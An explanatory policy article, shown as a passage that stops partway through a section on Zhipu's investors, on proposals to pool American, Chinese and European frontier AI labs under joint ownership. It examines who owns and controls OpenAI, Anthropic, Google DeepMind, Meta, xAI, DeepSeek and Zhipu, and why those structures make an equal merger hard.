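# Unlike Owners: Why American, Chinese and European AI Labs Are Hard to Pool on Equal Terms

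## What pooling frontier labs means, and who proposes it

A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. Most are American or Chinese: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in the United States, and DeepSeek and a handful of others in China. Since 2023, several academics and policy researchers have proposed that governments run one such lab together, but they disagree about whether to include China. The existing labs have very different owners, so it is hard to say what merging them on equal terms would mean.

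Pooling means placing labs, or their staff, models and computing power, under one project that several states share. In the loosest form, labs lend researchers and chips to the project and otherwise carry on as before. The tightest form is absorption, in which a lab stops developing frontier models on its own and becomes part of the joint project. Pooling is symmetric when each side contributes and receives on equal terms, by some stated measure. The measure has to be stated because two sides can contribute the same amount of money but different numbers of chips, or have equal votes but get different amounts back.

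### What there is to pool

The best-known part of a lab is its model weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model works. Anyone with the weight files and enough chips can run the model. A lab also has its training code and the unpublished know-how that people in the field call algorithmic secrets. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, say a country must secure weights, secrets and computing power to keep a lead. They judged that labs guarded their secrets poorly and that the secrets could easily cross borders.

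Staff and computing power are harder to move, because researchers can resign and the chips often belong to someone else. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, observed that rising costs had driven all the frontier AI companies into partnerships with the largest cloud providers. A lab that relies on a cloud provider's data centres can contribute only its contract to use them, and the provider may have to agree before anyone else can take over that contract. Customers and data suppliers may also have to agree to the transfer of their contracts.

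A promise to "contribute a lab" could therefore mean several things. A lab that gives a partner a copy of its weights can still train a better model next month, but a lab that hands over its researchers and chips stops being an independent developer.

### Cooperation that leaves the labs where they are

Most of what governments discuss as AI cooperation is not pooling. Regulation puts duties on a lab but leaves it in business. Under Belfield's proposal, companies would notify the government before a large training run, report on their security and share safety test results, and an international agency would later check that each country enforced such rules. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American AI and chip companies signed on September 29, 2026, is weaker. It sets no penalties and does not address how fast labs develop AI, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed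 of Frontier AI* (2026) points out.

A treaty can also limit development itself. Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, favour a worldwide halt on frontier AI until researchers can show that it is safe to resume. Under a halt, every lab could keep its owners, staff and files but would have to stop frontier work.

Governments can also build a new public lab beside the existing ones. People often call this a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry and colleagues expected a publicly funded project like this to have different incentives from private companies and to push those companies to compete on different things. On December 2, 2026, the French presidency announced a European project of this kind, the European Future AI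 Lab (EFAI), in the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Seven countries back it. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), it is a non-profit that combines public computing time with €800 million of private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts its initial funding at over €1 billion and its expected start in the second quarter of 2027. EFAI pools European resources but absorbs no existing lab.

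The cooperation proposed or agreed between the US and China is more limited still, and none of the measures described here would move researchers or chips. In May 2026 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would support a US-led global AI body with China as a member, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S*. Elon Musk suggested that the top firms of both countries evaluate one another's models before release, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs*. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents.

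### Proposals that would take over the frontier

*Taking control* (2023) proposes a Multinational Artificial General Intelligence Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only project in the world allowed to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. A global cap on computing power would keep everyone else below the frontier. MAGIC would pool researchers from around the world but not existing labs, which would have to stop their frontier work and would not become part of the consortium.

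Belfield's "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership" would include the labs. The United States, its allies and leading Western companies would jointly buy a generation of advanced chips, train one model as a pilot, and scale up if that went well. Later they would absorb the remaining private and national projects. Training runs outside the partnership would stay legal, but chip makers would sell it their newest products preferentially, and perhaps eventually exclusively, for a set period, so a company that wanted to work at the frontier would have to join. The partnership is openly unequal, since Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions and consult its allies and the companies, much as it does in the F-35 fighter programme.

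This design excludes China. Belfield calls a joint US-China project "neither feasible nor desirable". CERN and the International Space Station could include adversaries because they were mainly scientific. Frontier AI has far greater military uses, and Belfield considers the risk of espionage and model theft too high.

The philosophers William MacAskill and Nick Bostrom and a group at Oxford have also published designs for international projects. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher in Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor in Houston, want to merge a leading American lab with a leading Chinese one, which raises the question of unlike owners more sharply than the other proposals do.

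### The joint lab of Goldstein and Salib

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, start from the possibility that the first country with a sufficiently powerful AI could gain unassailable military dominance. A country that saw itself falling behind would then have reason to attack before the leader finished, so both countries would be safer if they reached that level at the same time.

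Goldstein and Salib reject arms control, the obvious precedent, because the same general-purpose AI models do both civilian and military work. Building fewer missiles frees money for hospitals, but a state that gives up frontier AI also gives up civilian benefits such as new drugs. They expect the civilian work to matter more than the military work.

They turn instead to the fact that models, unlike missiles, are non-rivalrous. One person's use of a model does not interfere with another's, because a model is computer code that anyone who holds it can copy at almost no cost. If the leader hands over a copy, the laggard catches up at once and the leader keeps everything it had. In principle, two governments could end the race by promising to share every new model.

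They do not trust such a promise, because either government could secretly train a better model and share the worse one without the other knowing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a mathematical model of competing labs, describes a gentler scheme with the same weakness. If every lab published its capability findings at once, all would work from one shared frontier, each would bear the full risk that its own research added, and the race would slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. But a lab could break the arrangement by holding back its best finding.

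So Goldstein and Salib propose that the two countries jointly own the source, in a loose sense of "own". Two of the most successful labs, say OpenAI and DeepSeek, would merge their talent, knowledge and intellectual property into a single lab called OpenSeek. Both governments would channel their AI investments into it until it had the most computing power in the world, and it would offer the highest pay. As long as OpenSeek remained the best lab, each country would know it was at the frontier because it had access to OpenSeek's products.

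OpenSeek would train one base model and then adapt it into two versions, one for each country's political context and values. The two governments would also split inference compute, the computing power used to run a finished model, roughly equally. A country with 1/10,000 as much inference compute as its rival could run only 1/10,000 as many copies, so the same model would be worth far less there.

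That last condition implies that a model is only partly non-rival. Copying the file is free, but the chips and electricity needed to run it are not. Boris Babic and Brian Wong similarly argue in Fortune (2026) that a developer can shut users out of a model, as OpenAI did with Chinese users, and that every additional user takes up energy and data. An even split of inference compute is therefore the most demanding term of the deal, and the burden falls on the side with more chips.

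The merger does not solve the secrecy problem either, because each government would still have to believe that the other had no better lab hidden away. Goldstein and Salib (2025) had addressed this seven weeks earlier in their first sketch, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*. They answered that the most powerful systems will probably need large, conspicuous industrial facilities, and that each side would need to see only the other's very best models. That answer is reasonable as long as the best models need the biggest data centres.

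Goldstein and Salib's case also depends on the two countries being close. The first essay compares the race to a ten-mile run in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. Two runners at the starting line should agree to cancel it, but a runner who starts half a mile from the finish, against an opponent at mile zero, may rationally run. Two days after he met Xi in September 2026, President Trump reasoned like the runner with the head start. "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot," he said, according to Reuters' *Trump says he does not want to 'integrate' with China on AI* (2026). Goldstein and Salib could accept this logic and dispute the size of the lead, but in March 2025 they put the best public Chinese model a generation behind the best American one.

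Goldstein and Salib say little about the companies. Their March sketch has an American and a Chinese chief executive, and gives the two countries equal control over governance and equal shares of the profits, which they would collect as tax. A tax claim is not a shareholding, so somebody would still own OpenSeek's shares and keep the profits after tax. They do not explain who that would be, what OpenAI's existing investors would receive for their shares, or how the Chinese party-state (the ruling Communist Party and the government it directs) would fit into a company with two chief executives.

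### Owning, controlling and delivering a lab

Ownership is a claim on a company's shares and profits, while control is the power to decide what the company does. Either can exist without the other. For example, an invented company called Tern trains one good model and has 100 shares. The founder's shares carry ten votes each, and everyone else's carry one. A public fund holds a single share, which also gives it the right to block any transfer of Tern's model.

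| Holder | Shares | Part of the profits | Votes | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 20 | 20% | 200 | 72% |
| Outside investors | 79 | 79% | 79 | 28% |
| Public fund | 1 | 1% | 1 | under 1% |

The investors own most of Tern and the founder controls it. If the public fund bought 60 shares from the investors, it would own 61% of the company but cast only 22% of the votes.

Suppose the government behind the fund promises another government that Tern will join a shared project. Its veto won't help, because it can only block a transfer. It needs the founder's consent, a law that compels the founder, or the money for a buyout. Even then, the investors may sue, the cloud provider may keep foreign engineers out of its data centre, and the best researchers may leave. A government can deliver a lab if it can make a lab in its territory do what the government has promised abroad.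 A government with no shares in Tern might do this easily if it licenses Tern's products, can stop the founder from leaving the country, and has courts that will not hear the investors' claims.

The usual description of the two AI powers blurs these distinctions. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) attributes American AI innovation to private investment and Chinese AI innovation to state policy planning. Most Chinese labs are founder-run companies, some with state money in them, but this contrast makes it easy to assume that the state owns them and that private companies own the American labs. Calling the American labs "private" is also misleading. No state owns them, but some are no longer private in the financial sense, because their shares trade on a stock exchange.

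A publicly listed company is harder to absorb because a buyer has to deal with a market price and many shareholders. Belfield put the cost of nationalising the leading American companies at market rates in the trillions of dollars, and expected strong legal and political opposition to taking them for less. Technology companies made up about a third of the S&P 500's value when he wrote, and he doubted that any US government would risk a sharp fall in the stock market by cutting them off from AI profits. He also noted that the Defense Production Act, the law Washington would most likely use, mainly requires companies to fill government orders ahead of others. Barnett and Scher consider a US national project dangerous, but still list how it could bring in other developers as a research priority. The possible inducements they give include money, chips, help with security, patriotism and legal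 compulsion.

Suppose Washington and Beijing each agree to contribute their country's leading lab. The American government does not own its lab, so it would have to buy it, persuade its shareholders and managers, or pass a law that survives in court. The Chinese government may not own its lab either, but it might be able to deliver it with an instruction, at little cost to its treasury. It might also keep instructing the Chinese managers after the merger, while the American government would have no comparable power over the American ones. A European signatory could hardly make the same offer, since Europe would mostly be contributing public computing power.

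## Who owns the American labs

Five American companies train models at or near the frontier: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta, and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's lab xAI. Outside investors and staff own most of the shares, but a few founders, trustees or foundation directors can usually outvote the investors. The US government would have to win over those few people before it could promise a lab to a joint project.

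### OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. In October 2025 it converted the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. At the time, OpenAI reported that Microsoft held about 27%, the nonprofit (now called the OpenAI Foundation) about 26%, and staff and other investors the remaining 47%. New investment has since diluted these stakes. SoftBank, a Japanese technology group, expected to hold about 13% after a further investment it announced in February 2026.

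The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI's shares but controls the company. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the Foundation appoints every OpenAI director and that its safety committee can veto safety-related decisions. Microsoft's stake does not let it elect any directors. But the Foundation is hardly independent of the company, since nearly all its directors also sit on OpenAI's board. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor whom Gioino interviewed, doubts that the current directors are any more constrained than those of 2023.

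OpenAI's earlier directors had the legal power to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and used it in November 2023. Nearly all of the 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board took him back. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, point out that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Altman stayed, all but one of the original directors left, and the researchers who seemed most concerned about safety eventually left to found potential competitors. A board that signed OpenAI over to a joint project with a Chinese lab could face the same revolt, and the staff might leave for good.

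Microsoft also has a right, independent of its shares, to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032 under the October 2025 agreement. A joint project that absorbed OpenAI would therefore acquire technology that an outside company could already use.

OpenAI filed draft papers for a stock market listing in June 2026, when investors valued it at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, reviews such drafts in confidence, so the filing has not given the public an up-to-date list of shareholders. In September Sam Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public", according to Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026). OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027. It is trying to raise up to $20 billion at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion.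 It lowered both figures because investors showed less interest than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

### Anthropic

Much more is public about Anthropic, which listed on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026. Its largest outside shareholders are Amazon, with 14.6%, and Google, with 13.4%, according to prospectus figures in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Both companies supply Anthropic and compete with it, and neither can vote on general matters. Anthropic separates financial stakes from voting rights through five classes of shares, which its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines as follows.

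| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires a vote |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects a majority of the board |
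| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters |

The general vote fills three of the seven board seats, so the founders' single share decides all three. The Long-Term Benefit Trust fills the other four. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. The current trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), so they could bring about a merger only through the directors they elect.

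Anthropic's founders would keep their power even if they sold most of their shares. They each own about 240 million Class A shares, together roughly an eighth of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80% of this wealth. But their special share keeps its 50.1% of the vote whatever they sell and however much new stock Anthropic issues, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the special share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share lapses once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

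Shareholders have also been able to override the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original design, in which a supermajority of stockholders could do so, with the required supermajority growing over time. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch" and contrast it with OpenAI, where investors cannot remove the Foundation's directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the structure Anthropic adopted for the listing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. An employee who joins a competitor loses their voting stock.

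Amazon and Google get their leverage from contracts instead. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Zinner puts all of Anthropic's commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. A joint project that absorbed Anthropic would have to take over these commitments or negotiate its way out of them.

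### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Each of the other three labs is part of a larger company, so it has no outside shareholders of its own. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns all of it. In 2025, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had a little over a tenth of Alphabet's shares but a little over half of its votes, because they hold most of a special class of shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg had about 13% of Meta's shares and about 61% of its votes. Before SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, Musk reportedly owned about 42% of SpaceX and had 79% of its votes.

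Alphabet's shareholders own Google DeepMind together with Google Search and YouTube, and cannot vote on the lab alone. A joint project would have to separate the lab from Alphabet and then arrange for Alphabet's products to keep using its models. But Alphabet designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres, so it could contribute the lab and much of the computing power the lab needs without an outside provider's permission, which OpenAI and Anthropic could not do. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the British government might expect a say.

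### Who would have to agree to a hand-over

OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet are Delaware corporations. Merging such a company into another, or selling substantially all its assets, requires approval from the board and then from holders of a majority of the votes.

Four of Anthropic's seven directors make a majority of the board, and four of its seven founders can direct the share that carries 50.1% of the vote. In principle, eight people or fewer could approve a merger that every outside investor opposed. More consents may be needed, since Gioino noted before the listing that certain decisions required a supermajority of the board, and Delaware law gives a class of shareholders a separate vote on some charter changes that would harm that class. No merger could pass without the founders, because everyone else has only 49.9% of the vote.

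OpenAI's Foundation could appoint a board that favoured a merger, but it does not own enough shares to win an ordinary shareholder vote alone. It would need the votes of Microsoft or many other shareholders. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise the nonprofit, would probably have to agree as well. They negotiated the terms of the 2025 restructuring, and Fried expects OpenAI to go back to them if it wants to change those terms.

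Alphabet could part with Google DeepMind, and Meta with its AI division, without a shareholder vote, because neither unit is substantially all of its parent company. A board resolution would be enough, which legally makes these the easiest American labs to hand over. But Page and Brin can replace Alphabet's directors, and Zuckerberg can replace Meta's, so either board would be unlikely to act against them.

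The directors' legal duties also differ. When directors of an ordinary Delaware company sell control of it, the courts expect them to seek the best price reasonably available, and shareholders would sue a board that gave away a valuable lab for the sake of international stability. Directors of a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, have more freedom. Anthropic's directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly, so they could defend taking less money from a joint project if they honestly thought it was safer. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI went further and promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first.

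This makes the mission bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic more important to a pooling deal than their small financial claims suggest. Most critics expect the people on these bodies to give in to investors. Fried and Reiter worry that they may also do too much, because nobody can hold them to account. Their example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors refused in 2021 to renew a licence for sales in Israel, against the wishes of the parent company, Unilever. Unilever lost billions in market value, then gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream there. A trustee with that much independence could accept a joint lab that investors hated, or could reject one at any price after deciding that sharing models with Beijing endangers humanity.

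Minority shareholders usually cannot stop a deal, but they can make it slow and expensive. Holders who reject a cash merger can ask a Delaware court to set a fair price for their shares. In a listed public benefit corporation, holders with 2% of the stock or $20 million worth, whichever is less, can sue the directors for failing to balance interests as required. At Anthropic's size, $20 million is a tiny fraction of the company, so thousands of investors could probably qualify alone or together.

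Some of the minority holders are foreign governments. GIC, a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund, co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026, and MGX, a state-backed fund in Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Neither fund has enough votes to veto a merger, but the organisers of a US-China lab would have to buy them out or keep them as shareholders. Two governments that wanted to share a lab equally might therefore find that a third already owned part of it.

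### What a listing changes

A public listing gives a government more owners to compensate, but not necessarily more to persuade. By the figures in Lichtenberg, Anthropic sold the public about $81 billion of stock at $83 a share, or roughly 7% of the shares outstanding. Staff and earlier investors can sell more over time, and the list of owners changes every trading day. But the founders received their 50.1% of the vote as part of the same listing, and Anthropic warns Class A holders in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

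OpenAI could well follow this pattern. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of stock, according to data from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites.

Anthropic had to publish 33 exhibits with its first public filing. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes their contents, including the terms on which the chip company Broadcom finances Anthropic's equipment rent and two agreements that let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, vote the shares of charitable holders. Anthropic blacked out chip prices, the revenue targets it must meet to receive Google's funding, and other terms it considers confidential.

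Once listed, a company must report its finances every quarter and normally disclose a major contract outside its ordinary business within four business days of signing it. Anthropic therefore could not keep an agreement to join an international project private. Investors would read the main terms within a week, the share price would move, and opponents could go to court before anyone had transferred any chips. An unlisted OpenAI could keep such an agreement private for longer. Financial disclosures contain little about model weights or unpublished research, so a foreign partner would learn much about Anthropic's debts but almost nothing about its best unreleased model.

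### A government stake

Washington could gain a formal position in the labs by becoming a shareholder. President Trump raised the idea in June 2026, and Senator Bernie Sanders has his own version. In July OpenAI reportedly discussed a government stake of 5%, which would be worth $62.5 billion at the valuation the company is now seeking.

Anthropic listed four months later without creating a share class for the government. It put about 5% of the company into a Public Benefit Fund, but the fund is Anthropic's own, and the fund's shares carry no general vote.

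A passive 5% stake would give the government very little power to bring a lab into a pool. At OpenAI, the government could not elect any directors, because the Foundation appoints them all. At Anthropic, the founders would outvote the government in a general vote even if it bought every Class A share. At Meta, 5% of the company, held in ordinary shares, would carry about 2% of the votes.

The US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel is an example of "passive" ownership. In August 2025 the government agreed to take 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had already promised. It received no board seat and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The only term aimed at Intel's conduct is a warrant, which lets the government buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel stops owning a majority of its foundry business, which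 makes chips for other companies. The warrant makes selling that majority more costly for Intel's other shareholders, but the government could not use it to force Intel to give a factory to anyone.

Washington had leverage over Intel before it owned any of the company's shares. Two weeks before the deal that gave the government its stake, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. The government controlled billions of dollars in grants that Intel was counting on, and the president could do the company serious political damage. This pressure led to the shareholding. AI labs also need government contracts, permits and export licences, which Washington can use as leverage over a lab whether or not it owns 5% of it.

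A stake with special rights would be stronger. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the US government took a "golden share" that lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or shifting production abroad. With a similar share in OpenAI, the president could block a transfer of its models to a foreign partner but could not force one. The public fund's veto at Tern has the same limit.

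## State money in Chinese AI companies

The US government has only discussed taking a stake in an AI lab, but the Chinese state already holds shares in several. Most of these stakes are small, and many carry no voting rights. They are spread among national funds, state-owned companies and city governments, so a foreign partner could not deal with the state as a single shareholder.

Much of the money moves through government guidance funds, which public bodies set up with public money to draw other investors into industries the government wants to promote.

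### How a guidance fund works

Suppose Tern, the invented company from earlier, were Chinese, and a city wanted it to move there. The city's finance bureau would create a fund, announce a target of 1 billion yuan (about $150 million), pay in 200 to 300 million from its budget, and seek the rest from outside investors. Luong, Arnold and Murphy (2021) explain in *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* that most funds aim to raise 70 to 80% of their money this way. Many of the outside investors are state-owned companies and banks, although Chinese officials call their money "social capital", a term that suggests it is private. When Shandong province audited four of its funds in 2018, the government and provincial state-owned companies had supplied about 80% of the capital.

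The fund is normally a limited partnership, in which the limited partners supply the money and a general partner chooses the investments. The general partner may be a state investment company or a hired professional, but officials often keep some influence over those choices. In 2019 the research firm Zero2IPO reported that government finance or asset departments had final approval over investments in 29% of funds and seats on the investment committee in 25%.

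The fund could buy shares in Tern directly or put money into another fund that does. Either way, the city would probably attach a local reinvestment condition, which requires part of the money to go to companies in its area. A consultant who reviewed more than 60 local funds in 2017 found that many required half, down from about 70% a few years earlier. Tern might qualify by moving its headquarters to the city or opening a subsidiary there.

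The fund eventually has to get its money out, which it can do by selling its shares if Tern lists on a stock exchange. But officials worry about being blamed for losing public money, so the contract may include a buy-back clause. If Tern misses a profit target or fails to list by an agreed date, the company or its founder must buy the shares back, typically at cost plus interest. Chinese analysts call this "debt disguised as equity", and it has led to a growing number of lawsuits. If Tern joined an international lab, it might never list and might leave the city, so the fund could demand its money back. That would make the merger more expensive, but the clause alone would not let the fund block it.

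In January 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, tried to curb the competition between cities. Its new guidelines stopped local governments from setting up funds solely to attract companies and gave funds more ways to sell their holdings, according to KrASIA's *How will China’s government investment funds evolve under new guidelines?*

Chinese government guidance funds often raise much less than their announced targets. Luong and colleagues report that in early 2020 China had 1,741 of these funds, which had raised 4.76 trillion yuan, or 43% of their combined target of 11 trillion. Some funds also left money idle. In 2018 the National Audit Office found that one in six of the provincial venture funds it sampled had never invested in anything. The gap between targets and money has persisted. The combined target had reached 12.19 trillion yuan by 2023, according to *2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金 擘画行业高质量发展蓝图*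 (杨, 2025). *新规破解科创投资痛点* (张, 2026) counts 6.44 trillion yuan of commitments by 2024, about half as much, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same funds.

Even so, a Chinese start-up that raises money at home will find state investors hard to avoid. In the first half of 2024, institutions that the state controls or partly owns made more than 80% of commitments to Chinese venture capital.

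### The national funds

The central government set up the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund", in 2014 to build up the chip industry. Its largest early shareholders were the finance ministry (about 26%), the investment arm of the China Development Bank (23%) and the state tobacco monopoly (14%). No private investor took part in the first phase. A third phase followed in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan.

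The National AI Industry Investment Fund dates from January 2025 and has about 60 billion yuan, nearly all of it from the Big Fund's third phase. Two months later the head of China's economic planning agency announced a "state venture capital guidance fund" for AI and other advanced technology. Nover reports in *China announces a state-backed AI fund* that the new fund aims to raise $138 billion over 20 years from local governments and private companies. The record of earlier funds suggests treating that target with caution.

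### DeepSeek's first outside round

DeepSeek took no outside money for its first three years. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it with profits from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. When DeepSeek began looking for investors in April 2026, many people expected the state to be the lead investor. On May 19, *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) named the Big Fund as lead investor and described the first outside investment as coming from the Chinese government.

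Liang instead made the largest investment in the round himself in June, after The Information reported on May 8 that he planned to. DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan, and TrendForce's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion* (2026) lists the largest investments.

| Investor | Billion yuan | Votes in DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 | Yes |
| Tencent, an internet group | 10 | No |
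| CATL, a battery maker | 5 | No |
| JD.com, NetEase and IDG Capital | 3 each | No |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 1 | Yes |

The commercial investors had to put their money into a limited partnership that Liang manages, not into DeepSeek itself, according to Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* (2026). They have no votes and cannot sell for five years, unless DeepSeek lists sooner. In return, they see private financial information and get priority in later rounds. Only the national AI fund bought its shares directly, and it has votes and is free to sell.

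The round valued DeepSeek at a little over 330 billion yuan, so 1 billion yuan bought about 0.3% of the company. This is consistent with the company register, which gave the national AI fund 0.28% and the investors' partnership 8.52%, as 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) reported in July. The article did not name the Big Fund among the investors. Some of the Big Fund's money may have reached DeepSeek indirectly, since its third phase finances the AI fund, but that would not amount to leading the round.

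A shareholder with 0.28% of the votes cannot decide anything alone. Chinese law requires two-thirds of the votes to approve a merger of a company like DeepSeek, so a shareholder needs more than a third to block one. At other companies, Beijing has attached a board seat or a veto to holdings of about 1%, but the reports on DeepSeek mention only ordinary votes. The fund's direct stake is still useful because any registered shareholder, however small its holding, can attend meetings, read their minutes and ask to inspect the accounts.

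### The second round

In October DeepSeek raised another 105.5 billion yuan, about $15.8 billion. State investors supplied 27% of it, up from 2% of the June round, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a summary of The Information's reporting. DeepSeek had doubled the amount it was seeking, partly because chips were getting more expensive. During the talks, the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million.

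The new investors accepted the same terms. They invested, again without votes, through a second partnership that holds 17.3% of DeepSeek. The round valued DeepSeek at about 615.5 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). Liang owns 99% of a holding company whose share of this partnership fell from 83.33% to 0.0001%, but which is still its managing partner, as 郑 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. Liang therefore controls the partnership's stake in DeepSeek while owning almost none of that stake.

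Liang could dictate these terms because investors were competing to get in. In July he had suspended the talks, partly because he was annoyed that remarks attributed to him had spread online, according to Fan and Li (2026), *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) reports that when the talks resumed, investors who asked for better conditions were told there was nothing to negotiate, and at least one state investor stayed out because its own rules did not allow it to invest through such a structure. It also lists each investor's share of the partnership. Multiplying those shares by the partnership's exact stake in DeepSeek, 17.265%, gives the state-linked investors' indirect holdings.

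| Investor | Share of the partnership | Implied share of DeepSeek | Main state body behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 7.7% | 1.3% | Central state-assets regulator |
| Citic Securities | 7.7% | 1.3% | Citic Group, a central state conglomerate |
| China Life (through a fund) | 4.8% | 0.8% | Finance ministry |
| China Telecom | 2.9% | 0.5% | Central state-assets regulator |
| CICC, an investment bank (two vehicles) | 1.9% | 0.3% | An arm of the sovereign wealth fund |
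| SMIC, a chipmaker (through a fund) | 1.6% | 0.3% | Several state shareholders |

Together these investors hold about 4.6% of DeepSeek. The national AI fund put in a second billion yuan but is not listed among the partners, so it probably bought shares directly again. The register supports this, because DeepSeek's registered capital grew by slightly more than the partnership's portion. The difference is about 0.16% of the company, which is what 1 billion yuan would buy at the new valuation. That would bring the fund's stake to about 0.4% and the state-linked total to about 5%. Of that total, only the fund's 0.4% carries votes. In July, OpenAI reportedly discussed a stake of about 5% for the US government.

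The 5% is a rough measure of what the state owns. It is too high because China Telecom, Citic Securities and others on the list also have private shareholders, but too low because some state money is invested indirectly. For example, the private investment firm Monolith put 7.5 billion yuan into the round through a fund whose backers include Zijin Mining. Zijin's largest shareholder is an investment company owned by Shanghang, a rural county in Fujian province, so the county government has a very small indirect interest in the lab.

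The state's stake could soon change again. DeepSeek has hired Citic Securities, now one of its indirect shareholders, to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market. A listing would end the lock-up early and let state investors sell shares or buy more.

### Zhipu's cities and the other developers

Zhipu, a Beijing lab that grew out of Tsinghua University, has taken much more of its money from local governments. Caixin's *China’s Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* (2025) lists investors that belong to five cities. In March 2025, two state-owned companies in Hangzhou joined a round of more than 1 billion yuan. Zhuhai's Huafa Group invested 500 million yuan, and an investor from Chengdu's high-tech zone also took part. Beijing's city AI fund added 200 million in April, and two Shanghai state investors provided 1 billion in July.

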